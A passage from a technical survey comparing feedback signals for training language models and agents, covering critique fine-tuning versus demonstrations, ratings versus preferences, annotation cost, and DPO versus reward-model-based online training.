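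Rankings can also help when they come from a model no stronger than the student. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trained OPT-1.3B, a small early language model, on preferences from judges of different sizes. Results were nearly comparable with a judge of 125 million parameters, one the size of the student and one of 8 billion parameters. The student may have been too small to use the better judgments. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers a more general explanation: the difference in quality between two responses can guide a student even when the preferred response is itself weak. A weak judge's ranking can therefore be useful as long as it correctly identifies the better response.

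### Critiques as training targets

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) made a similar comparison between demonstrations and critiques. Given a question and someone else's solution, the student learns to predict the teacher's critique, using the ordinary SFT loss. In the earlier example, the input would be the problem 17 × 24 with the solution that ends in 418, and the target might be "17 × 4 is 68, not 78, so the total is 408". At test time the student answers questions directly and writes no critiques, so the method helps only if learning to critique also improves the student's own answers.

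The training questions came from WebInstruct, a collection of questions from educational websites, about two thirds of them in mathematics. GPT-4o judged only 56% of WebInstruct's solutions in the critique set correct. Wang and colleagues trained one version of each student on 50,000 critiques by GPT-4o. They trained other versions on the original solutions, on solutions that GPT-4o had judged correct, and on solutions that GPT-4o wrote. Only the last set of solutions has the same author as the critiques.

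Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.8 on six mathematics tests before this training. It averaged 57.1 after training on critiques written by GPT-4o and 50.4 after training on demonstrations written by GPT-4o. Critiques also led to higher scores than demonstrations on DeepSeek-Math-7B, by 3.5 points, and on Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model, by 11.8 points.

The 6.7-point advantage on Qwen2.5-Math-7B varies across tests. On Minerva-Math, which has university-level problems, the critique-trained student scored 42.3 and the demonstration-trained student scored 25.7. On grade-school problems, they scored 90.9 and 90.0. Two of the six tests are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems, and a difference of two problems on each accounts for almost 2 of the 6.7 points.

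Wang and colleagues also report large advantages for critiques over demonstrations on two other datasets, with averages of 53.3 against 37.5 on MetaMathQA and 53.2 against 47.3 on NuminaMath. These comparisons are much less informative, because the demonstrations were the datasets' original solutions and GPT-4o wrote only the critiques.

### What the controls rule out

Critiques tend to be longer than solutions, so a student trained on them may benefit from the extra tokens. To check this, Wang and colleagues selected critique examples about as long as the usual SFT data. The average fell only from 57.1 to 55.2, still well above 50.4, so length explains at most a small part of the advantage. But the two datasets still differ in content, since even a short critique can identify an error in a solution that the demonstration-trained student never sees.

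They also replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the critic, and the average fell to 52.0. They compare this with 40.4 for training on the approved solutions, but the comparison with GPT-4o's own demonstrations is more telling. Critiques from the weaker model scored 1.6 points higher than demonstrations from the stronger one. That lead is narrow, but it is evidence against the idea that critiques did better only because of who wrote them. The critic's knowledge clearly matters too, because using the weaker critic lowered the average by 5.1 points, which is most of the 6.7-point advantage GPT-4o's critiques had over its demonstrations.

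The most serious mismatch is that the critique set includes another solution to every question. This could help because the student reads an outside solution, which is often correct, and because GPT-4o may write a more accurate analysis when it has an attempt to work from. One ablation tests the first possibility. When the solutions came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, and so brought in no outside knowledge, critique training still averaged 55.1. The outside solutions therefore added about 2 points. The second possibility is untested, since nobody gave GPT-4o the same solutions before it wrote its demonstrations.

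Accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why the critiques worked so well. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of them and found mistakes in about 20%, including missed errors and objections to correct steps. Adding demonstrations didn't help. A mixture of 50,000 critiques and 50,000 solutions from AceMath, a large mathematics dataset, averaged 54.8, and training on the critiques and then the solutions averaged 51.6. If the critiques had helped only by supplying more mathematics, adding mathematics from another source should not have hurt. This suggests that the training task itself matters, though the critiques and solutions also had different authors.

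The choice of checkpoint adds some uncertainty. Wang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best on MATH-500, which is a sample of problems from MATH and one of the six tests. They did this for every method, but it favors methods whose scores fluctuate more during training.

### A second comparison with the opposite result

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* while testing a method of their own. They trained Llama-3.1-8B Instruct with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as its teacher, and S1.1-3B, a small model already tuned for mathematical reasoning, with the 32-billion-parameter S1.1 as its teacher. Each teacher wrote both the demonstrations and the critiques for the same 100,000 WebInstruct questions. This time, the models trained on demonstrations did better than those trained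 on critiques.

The table lists the comparisons in which one teacher supplied both signals. Scores are averages over six mathematics tests in the first three rows and five in the others, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Student | State before training | Questions | Teacher | Demonstrations | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Base model | WebInstruct | GPT-4o | 24.0 | 27.5 |
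| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | WebInstruct | GPT-4o | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | WebInstruct | GPT-4o | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Already tuned | WebInstruct | Llama-3.3-70B | 43.7 | 41.5 |
| S1.1-3B | Already tuned | WebInstruct | S1.1-32B | 41.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Already tuned | MetaMathQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 43.4 | 45.5 |

Neither signal improved the tuned students much. Llama-3.1-8B Instruct scored 41.3 before training and almost the same after training on critiques. S1.1-3B's score fell slightly. Its scores on the five tests before training average 39.7, although the paper's printed average is 35.4.

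Plain demonstrations and critique fine-tuning were both baselines for Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, so they had no obvious reason to favour the demonstrations. Their method trains the student to write the teacher's improved solution, given the student's own attempt and a critique of it. It beat both baselines, scoring 46.9 with Llama and 46.1 with S1.1-3B. The critiques seem to contribute, since results got worse when the researchers replaced them with critiques of other problems. However, the teacher wrote the improved solutions using the student's attempt and the critique, so they may also have been better than the plain demonstrations.

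### Base models and tuned models

The most obvious difference between the two papers is how much training the student model has already had. A base model has not been through post-training, so almost any set of careful explanations may teach it to reason at greater length and finish with a clear answer. An instruction-tuned model already does this. Training it only to write critiques may weaken some of the abilities it had.

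Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fit this explanation well. Llama-3.1-8B Instruct fell from 76.9% to 55.6% after training on Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o critiques, but scored 77.5% after training on its teacher's demonstrations. The original experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with much less instruction-following ability to lose. Critique training raised its score from 26.6% to 33.5%, slightly above the 32.5% from demonstrations. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also saw the training loss jump at the start of critique training, which they attribute to the sudden change from answering questions to commenting on answers.

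But the last row of the table doesn't fit the pattern. It has the same student and teacher as the row two above it, but the questions come from MetaMathQA, and critiques lead by 2.1 points. Most of that lead comes from grade-school mathematics, where training on demonstrations lowered the student's score from 85.3 to 79.8 and training on critiques raised it to 88.6. So a tuned student can learn from critiques, and demonstrations can make it worse at what it already does well.

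*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) provides another counterexample. It trained a reasoning model that had already undergone extensive post-training on demonstrations or critiques written by DeepSeek-R1 or by the student itself. R1's critiques gave the best results, ahead of its demonstrations, and also improved the student's ability to correct its own answers. On AIME 2024, one round of correction raised accuracy from 23.3% to 40.0% after training on R1's critiques and from 23.3% to 33.3% after training on the student's own, but the two final scores differ by only two problems.

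The training settings may explain as much as the state of the student. Wang and colleagues used batches of 512 examples, so one pass through their 50,000 critiques took about 100 updates. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used batches of 64 and twice as many examples, or about 1,560 updates. They also used a learning rate one fifth as high, which probably helped critique training. When they raised it to Wang and colleagues' value, the score for critique training on Llama fell from 39.3 to 30.1, on a slightly different set of tests. They take this as a sign that critique training is fragile. It may be, but a run with sixteen times as many updates at the same learning rate is much more aggressive than Wang and colleagues' run, and more likely to make a tuned model forget how to answer questions.

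The critics differed as well. When Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B Instruct on GPT-4o's critiques, with only half as many examples, it scored 43.5, close to the 43.7 it reached with its usual teacher's demonstrations. GPT-4o's critiques were evidently better training material than the Llama teacher's. If GPT-4o's demonstrations would have been better too, the order might not change, but licensing restrictions prevented the researchers from using GPT-4o directly.

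A teacher's skill at solving problems is also a poor guide to the value of its critiques. S1.1-32B scores 63.6 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, where GPT-4o scores 43.3. Yet when Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques by S1.1-32B, it averaged 42.2 across five tests (the paper gives the average as 46.9), compared with 48.9 for the model Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's critiques and released. Training settings may account for some of the gap. But critiquing requires finding and explaining errors, so the same teacher may be better at solving problems than at critiquing solutions, or the reverse.

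Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested critiques on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model from the original paper, but didn't train it on demonstrations from the same teacher. That comparison is the most useful missing experiment. Better results from critiques would point to the state of the student, while better results from demonstrations would point to the teacher or the training settings. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), which applies the method to many solutions of a single problem, also starts from pretrained models, so it doesn't help separate these explanations.

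On mathematics, it is unclear whether critiques work better than demonstrations from an equally informed teacher. Critiques had a large advantage for three base models in one laboratory's experiments. For tuned students, critiques did better in some comparisons and demonstrations in others. The gap was 2 or 3 points, and a couple of competition problems can account for much of that gap.

### Critiques and corrections for agents

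The newest comparison is more tightly controlled and moves from mathematics to agents, which are models that act over many steps by calling tools and talking to users. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained four student models, with between roughly 2 and 31 billion parameters, on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and on simulated website shopping. Each student first attempted the tasks. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every step and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each wrong one. The expert had privileged information, including the correct sequence of actions and the grading criteria.

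Zeng and colleagues used these annotations to build several training sets that differed only in how they treated the wrong steps. In two of them, the student's input included its own mistake and a message asking for an explanation and a better action. The training target was only the corrected action in one set and only the critique in the other. The attempts, the expert and the expert's knowledge were the same.

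Critiques beat corrections in all eight combinations of student and task, by 5.0 points on average. Much of that average comes from one case, in which a 4-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% on the shopping website with critiques and 37.1% with corrections. The other seven differences range from 1.5 to 5.6 points. Using both together added about 2 points over using the critique alone.

The consistency is impressive, but critiques and corrections from the same expert still differ in content. Suppose the student cancels a flight without checking whether the fare allows it. The corrected action might be to look up the booking. A critique can name the rule the student broke, which applies to many other conversations and also makes the right action easy to guess. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a critique can convey information that the corrected action doesn't. Their experiment therefore shows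 that critiques work better than corrections from an equally informed source, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain if the corrected action came with the same rule.

It also weakens the idea that tuned models can't learn from critique targets. These students were already usable agents before training, with success rates of up to 65%. Zeng and colleagues kept the students' own correct steps in the training data at a low weight, and ablations show this helped. Including ordinary responses may have prevented the kind of drift that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues observed, though no experiment has tested that directly.

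In one condition the 31-billion-parameter model was both expert and student, so the privileged information was the only outside source of knowledge. Training on critiques and corrections still raised its success rate by 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 on shopping. Training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone by about 2.5 points on each.

On customer service, the three smaller students lost 7.5 points on average when the expert wrote its critiques and corrections without the privileged information, about as much as they had gained from adding critiques to corrected actions. Two of the three then scored below students trained only on the informed expert's corrected actions, at 34.2% against 35.9% and 44.7% against 49.7%. Corrections alone from an informed expert can therefore teach a student more than corrections and critiques from an uninformed one.

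Comparisons with full demonstrations by the expert are more mixed. On customer service, copying the expert's complete attempts worked slightly better than critiques and corrections for two students and clearly worse for the third. On the shopping website, it reduced success to between 15% and 19%, well below where the students had started, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. The comparison between demonstrations and critiques is confounded here, since the critic had seen the correct actions, whereas the demonstrations came from a model that solves only 53% of the shopping tasks itself. Still, missing information doesn't easily explain why the students did so much worse than before training. It looks more like they reached situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

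*Opera* (2026) found that the two approaches matched more closely in programming. Its critic drew on a stronger model's expertise to guide a weaker student through coding tasks, and the student then trained on its own guided attempts. On code repositories outside the training set, this worked as well as training on the stronger model's attempts, and it better preserved the student's general abilities.

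A weaker model can write useful critiques for a stronger one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40.0% of competition problems on its first try critiqued the answers of one that solved 71.7%, and the stronger model improved when it revised them. The stronger model used the critiques at test time and wasn't trained on them. Some of its gain may have come from getting a second attempt. Poor critiques helped less. A weaker model can notice an error in a solution it couldn't have written, so teachers' own test scores are an unreliable way to match what they know.

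## Several kinds of feedback from the same annotators

Even when the same AI teacher gives every kind of feedback, some kinds may be based on better information than others. Simulation partly solves this problem. If the experimenter knows the true reward, a program can convert it into any feedback format, so every format has the same source.

### One known reward, six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, studied six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments: six bodies that learn to run, hop or swim, one robot arm and three highway-driving tasks. To generate the feedback, they trained expert agents on the true reward and collected 50-step segments of behaviour from many stages of that training.

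| Feedback | How the program generates it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of segment rewards into ten equal bins and assigns 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Prefers the segment with the higher reward, skipping pairs that are nearly equal |
| Demonstration | Records the best expert's behaviour from a saved starting state |
| Correction | Pairs a segment with a better one by the expert from the same state |
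| Description | Groups similar states and actions into clusters and gives each cluster's average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Picks the cluster with the higher average reward |

For each type of feedback, they trained a reward model on 10,000 items and then trained a new agent on that reward model, with five repetitions. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer, one of the moving bodies. Comparisons, the standard choice for language models, had no general advantage. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the expert. In others, including Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

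Metz and colleagues imitated human error by adding noise to the reward before deriving comparisons from it, so that mistakes mostly affected segments of similar quality. They added noise to ratings in proportion to the ten-point scale and to descriptions in proportion to the range of rewards in a cluster. For demonstrations, which contain no reward values, they added noise to the states and actions. Descriptions were the most robust to noise in HalfCheetah, a running task. A little noise sometimes improved agents trained on corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences. These noise levels are only loosely comparable, because nobody knows how large an error in a rating corresponds to a given error in a demonstrator's movements.

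The experiment matches the types of feedback on source and number of items, but not on information. A comparison carries at most one bit and a rating at most 3.3 bits. A description gives the average reward of a small region of behaviour as a number, whereas a rating covers 50 steps at once, so descriptions also show where the reward is, much as process labels show where errors are. The demonstrations draw on an expert that had already learned what earns reward over a long training run. The experiment therefore doesn't establish why descriptions have an advantage, though the extra information is an obvious candidate.

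A study that tests reward models directly could also rank the signals differently from one that tests the agents trained on them. In Humanoid, reward models trained on demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward but still produced agents close to the expert. In Ant, reward models with a high correlation produced mediocre agents.

Simulated judges are also more consistent than people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) collected ratings from eight people in two simulated movement tasks. These people often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned about the same reward, but agents did only slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones. That is reassuring about ratings, though the study doesn't show how human demonstrations or descriptions would compare.

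### Ratings and preferences from the same people

The usual reward model, called a Bradley–Terry model, learns from preferences. A regression model learns to predict the rating that people gave a response. It was hard to tell which worked better because public datasets lacked suitable data of both kinds for the same responses.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected three kinds of feedback from the same annotators. They first rated two responses to a prompt on five attributes, including helpfulness. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. Removing pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average left 6,766 for training. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985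 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Training signal | How the model uses it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rating | Predicts the rating | 93.0 |
| Preference, direction only | Scores the preferred response higher | 91.5 |
| Preference with strength | Treats strength as a required gap between scores | 91.5 |
| Preference with strength | Gives strong preferences more weight | 92.7 |
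| Ratings, then preferences with strength | Combines the first and fourth methods | 93.7 |
| Preference, direction only | Writes which response is better | 90.0 |
| Preference with written reasons | Writes the reasons, then which response is better | 88.1 |

A study that compared only the first two rows would have reported a 1.5-point advantage for ratings. But two ratings also show how far apart the responses are, which a bare preference doesn't. Adding the strength of the preference removes 1.2 points of that advantage, and the remaining 0.3 is smaller than the sampling error of about half a point for a test this size. So the advantage of ratings comes mostly from the extra information they contain. The loss function still has to make use of that information, since treating the same strengths as a required gap gained nothing. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues similarly conclude that the format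 matters little as long as the model can use everything the annotators recorded.

Ratings and preferences still aren't interchangeable. Preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness ratings, but when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. This may be why the combination scored highest. In early experiments, preferences that the researchers derived from existing ratings made poor training data. They suspect that people who rate responses one at a time have different expectations from people who compare them. If so, asking the same person about the same response in a different way changes the information they give as well as its form.

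### Written reasons

More surprisingly, the last two rows of the table show that training on the written reasons lowered the score by almost two points, even though the reasons came with the verdict and contained more information than the verdict alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the model can learn why one response is better more effectively on its own than by copying human explanations. Their dataset was small, though, and using up to three reasons per task instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1.

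One explanation would be that the reasons contain nothing useful. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3, a later dataset with preferences, scores and comments from several annotators per item. Using a method similar to the measure of usable information described earlier, the researchers fitted simple classifiers to predict the majority preference from one annotator's preference, then added that annotator's score, then the comment. The preference supplied most of the information and the other two added little, which is partly built into the test because one person's vote is a good guide to how the majority voted. However, the comments do contain something that bare preferences lack, since they carried about 0.9 bits of information about how strong the preference was, while comments shuffled between annotators carried none.

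Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found a way to use comments without making the model copy them. Their reward model writes a critique of two responses and then picks one. It can easily pick the right response for a bad reason: even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques with 26% of its correct choices. During reinforcement learning, they therefore gave a bonus when the choice was correct and the critique made the same main points as the human annotator's. With everything else unchanged, the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests from 61.6 to 63.4. (The paper prints 64.8 for the second figure, which doesn't match its seven scores.)

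Another group reran the method and didn't reproduce the gain. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two other models on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The bonus method averaged 66.3 on one model, compared with 65.9 for preferences alone, and 67.2 on the other, compared with 67.4. Copying the human critiques with SFT did worse on both models and left one of them below its starting score.

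Li and colleagues' own method did much better, with averages of 69.2 and 70.3. It turns the human critiques into checklists of points that a good critique should cover, and trains a helper model to write such checklists for pairs without human critiques. The checklists give the reward model a more detailed reward, and hints for another attempt when all its choices are wrong. Performance rose steadily as the researchers increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preference labels. But this isn't good evidence that the critiques add information, because a much larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the original checklists and marked critiques against them, so every additional human critique also brought more of Qwen's judgment into training.

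### When the critic knows more than the annotator

Outside knowledge is an even bigger issue when a model writes the critiques. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott et al., 2024) started with 5,000 pairs of chatbot responses labelled by people. A language model critiqued each response separately, without seeing which one the annotator preferred. The reward model then took each response and its critique as input, both in training and at test time.

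They repeated this with six critics, keeping the human labels the same. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 16 points for a 7-billion-parameter base model and 14 points for a 35-billion-parameter one. Critiques by Command R+, another large model, raised it by 10 and 6 points. Critiques by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model made the smaller reward model worse. Since the labels and the format stayed the same, the differences between critics must come from the information in their critiques and how well it is expressed. The critiques also didn't help a reward model that started from a version of the 35-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on preferences. That version may already have contained much of the same information.

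Ye and colleagues argue that the benefit isn't merely knowledge passed on from the critic. To test this, they had Command R+ score each response from 0 to 10 and counted how often the better response got the higher score. It did far worse than the reward models with critiques on reasoning and on difficult chat questions. But its accuracy on reasoning was only 7%, where random guessing would give 50%, probably because most pairs received equal scores, which this method counts as errors. So the test probably understates the critic's ability to identify the better response. Giving the reward model the critic's numerical score instead of its text would better test whether the text matters.

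Ye and colleagues also estimate that 5,000 pairs with Command R+ critiques are about as useful as 90,000 pairs without them. The baseline for this estimate is weak, since models trained on 5,000 pairs without critiques picked the better response in ordinary chat only 20% to 39% of the time. With 200,000 pairs, the advantage of Command R+ critiques had nearly disappeared.

### Equal items, equal time or equal information

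A claim that one critique is worth eighteen preferences compares them by number of items, which makes little sense if one takes much longer to produce than the other. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) instead fixes the amount spent on annotation and studies how to divide it between demonstrations and preferences. An experimenter could also hold the amount of information equal, but information is the hardest of the three to measure.

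The theory has the same problem with counting. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less uncertainty about a reward than demonstrations do, because a comparison can involve any two behaviours, while a demonstration only ranks a behaviour against alternatives with the same starting point. But the proof considers all the feedback of each type that a teacher could give, rather than an equal number of each. A single optimal demonstration shows that a behaviour is at least as good as every alternative from its starting point, which could take a great many comparisons to establish.

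Few studies from 2025 and 2026 collect several kinds of feedback from the same people and train a separate model on each. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Four annotators read pairs of long responses by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, gave reasons, and chose the better response. The same Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages, so the rewrites did not rely on a stronger model. Each original response and its rewrite became a new preference pair.

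With 277 pairs of each kind, models trained on the rewrites reached an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess) of 1612 with human judges, and models trained on the annotators' own choices reached 1465. Using every intermediate edit as a separate pair gave 1,303 pairs but raised the rating only to 1634. A random selection of 277 of those pairs gave 1620, so the number of pairs explains little of the advantage. Time also explains little of it, because the full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses and a simple choice took 419. However, the experiment can't separate information from mechanism, because the comments contain far more information than the choices. The models trained on rewrites also had an extra round of SFT, although that SFT had no effect on its own. The ratings are also uncertain, since they come from 263 human judgments.

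The nine percent increase in time won't hold everywhere. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators had to read long, difficult texts before they could choose. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took about 57 seconds to judge an item and another 275 to 309 seconds to explain their reasoning aloud, so an explained judgment took about six times as long as a plain one. By contrast, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that asking about several aspects of the same two robot videos reduced the time per label by a factor of about 1.85.

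These differences in annotation time can change which kind of feedback looks more valuable. Li and colleagues tested one method that used only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, and it scored 65.9 and 66.6 on their two models. Preferences alone scored 65.9 and 67.4 but used all 60,000 pairs. Per pair, the critiques look about five times as valuable. At *PERSONAJUDGE*'s rates, though, annotators could make about 72,000 plain judgments in the time needed for 12,000 explained ones, which removes the advantage. This calculation is rough, and nobody ran the preference-only method on just the 12,000 pairs, so the other 48,000 may have contributed very little.

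Demonstrations and preferences give a more extreme example. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method for teaching a model one person's writing style from a few examples. After a short round of SFT on the examples, the model writes its own versions, and DITTO trains it to prefer the person's text to these versions and to those from earlier rounds. These extra comparisons take no human effort and add no information about the person beyond the assumption that people prefer their own writing. In a study with 16 people who each gave four demonstrations, the change in mechanism raised the win rate against other methods' outputs from 55.5% for SFT to 68.8% for DITTO, using the same demonstrations.

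One of the researchers then wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 preference pairs. Training on the preferences performed worse than DITTO, even when the model that produced the pairs had first learned from the demonstrations. The table compares what went into the demonstrations and the preferences. The time estimate uses the 57 seconds from *PERSONAJUDGE*. The estimate for demonstrations assumes 200-token emails with half a bit per token, as in the earlier example.

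| Measure | Demonstrations | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 4 | 500 |
| Annotator time | Not recorded | About 8 hours |
| Information | About 400 bits | At most 500 bits |

By number of items, the demonstrations were more than 125 times as efficient. They probably took less time too, unless each email took two hours to write. But the two kinds of feedback contained similar amounts of raw information, and the bits that matter here are those that describe the writer's style, because the model is supposed to learn style. The preferences probably carried far fewer than 500 useful bits. If neither of two generic emails sounds like the writer, choosing between them reveals little about how the writer writes. This is why the choice set matters in Jeon and colleagues' model. So the four demonstrations may have worked better because they contained more relevant information. The data come from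 one person, who helped design the method.

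## The same data under different training methods

DITTO and SFT learned from the same four demonstrations, so extra annotation can't explain why DITTO did better. Other researchers have also kept the dataset the same and changed only the training method. Most use preference data and compare direct preference optimisation with training through a reward model.

### Two ways to train on preferences

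Let $y_w$ be the preferred response to a prompt $x$, and $y_l$ the rejected one. A reward model $r$ learns to score $y_w$ higher by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts a difference in scores into the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. The student $\pi$ then writes new responses, and RL maximises

$$\mathbb E\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

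The second term penalizes the student for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the student as it was before this stage. Researchers call this online training because the reward model scores responses that the student writes during training.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO, which removes the reward model. The best student for a given reward has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. Substituting this into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the student itself:

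$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in brackets is then $\ln 4$, so the student's implied reward assigns probability 0.8 to the annotator's choice. Basic DPO is offline, since the pairs are fixed and the student generates no responses during training.

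*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with the RL algorithm PPO by training a 13-billion-parameter student on five preference datasets. PPO did better on all five, but only by 0.7 points on average over 11 benchmarks. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety lead comes from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where the student's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The choice of data mattered far more than the algorithm, with DPO-trained students averaging between 51.5 and 61.0 across 14 datasets of various sizes.

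A reward model can also bring in outside knowledge. When Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same preferences, the student's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 53 to 58, though its overall average rose by only 0.6 points. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another method with an explicit reward model, acknowledges that beating DPO isn't a "same-information comparison". It recommends a comparison with PPO that uses the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. That comparison would isolate the last stage of training, but it can't show whether having a reward model helps. Testing that requires a reward model that starts from the same model as the student and learns from the same preferences.

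### Why the reward model should make no difference

Swamy and colleagues make this comparison. The reward model adds no information to the preferences, by the data-processing inequality, and Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem predicts that training with or without the reward model produces the same final model.

The proof assumes that reward models and students are equally expressive, meaning that every possible reward is the log-probability some student gives to a response. Let $\hat\pi$ be the student whose log-probabilities best fit the preferences. The best-fitting reward model is then $\log \hat\pi$. For a reward $r$, the optimum of RL with a bonus for varied output is the student whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{r}$. When $r = \log \hat\pi$, that student is $\hat\pi$, which offline training finds directly. A similar argument covers DPO with a reference model, and neither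 argument depends on how many preferences there are or which responses they cover.

In practice, online training performed better. Swamy and colleagues used about 93,000 human comparisons to train Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. For the online version, the student generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair. Both versions used the DPO loss with the same settings, so only the pairs differed. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the student, so it could not pass on knowledge from a stronger model.

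With GPT-4o as the judge, the online students' summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than the offline students' at every amount of preference data tested. Extra training didn't cause the gap, since both versions took the same number of steps. The advantage also didn't depend on GPT-4o's judgments, because a round of online training improved the offline student on the training objective itself. This is about as clean as matched comparisons get, and the advantage comes mostly from the training mechanism.

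### Five explanations and their tests

Explaining the mechanism proved harder. Swamy and colleagues first considered five candidates, some from earlier papers.

| Proposed explanation | Test or argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own responses are inherently more useful | The labels come from a reward model that saw only the old data | No new information, so no obvious reason for a gain |
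| Offline training fails to keep the student close to the reference model | Use the same penalty in both versions | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier, even if they are redundant | Nearly triple the online training set by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only pairs written by the SFT model, with GPT-4o's choices | Online training still improved the offline student |
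| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar responses | Compare them with DPO's implied rewards on familiar responses | Reward models were already better there |

The fifth explanation is more incomplete than wrong. Reward models did pick better summaries from the students' new samples, but their accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons predicted this perfectly. The explanation therefore still needs to account for why reward models learn the original task better.

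Their rejection of the first explanation is less convincing, because it rests on an argument about information, and redundant data can still help gradient descent. Their test of the fourth explanation even gives the first some support. When the offline pairs came from the SFT model itself, online training from that same model did only about as well as offline training. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was merely relabelling the same kind of samples. Still, one version of the online advantage disappeared once both sides trained on the student's own responses. A further round, using fresh samples from an improved student, did help. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) builds a theory around this possibility. It studies how the responses a student samples change as the student improves, whereas earlier analyses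 treated coverage as fixed, and it attributes the benefit of on-policy training to that improvement.

### Judging and generating

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A simple rule such as "mentions the main problem and leaves out trivia" may separate good summaries from bad ones, while the policy that writes good summaries is much more complicated. If training needs fewer examples to find simple functions, the reward model will learn the rule quickly. RL then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. They prove that learning a reward model and then running RL is equivalent to fitting the preferences within this smaller set, and they know of no convenient way to impose the restriction directly.

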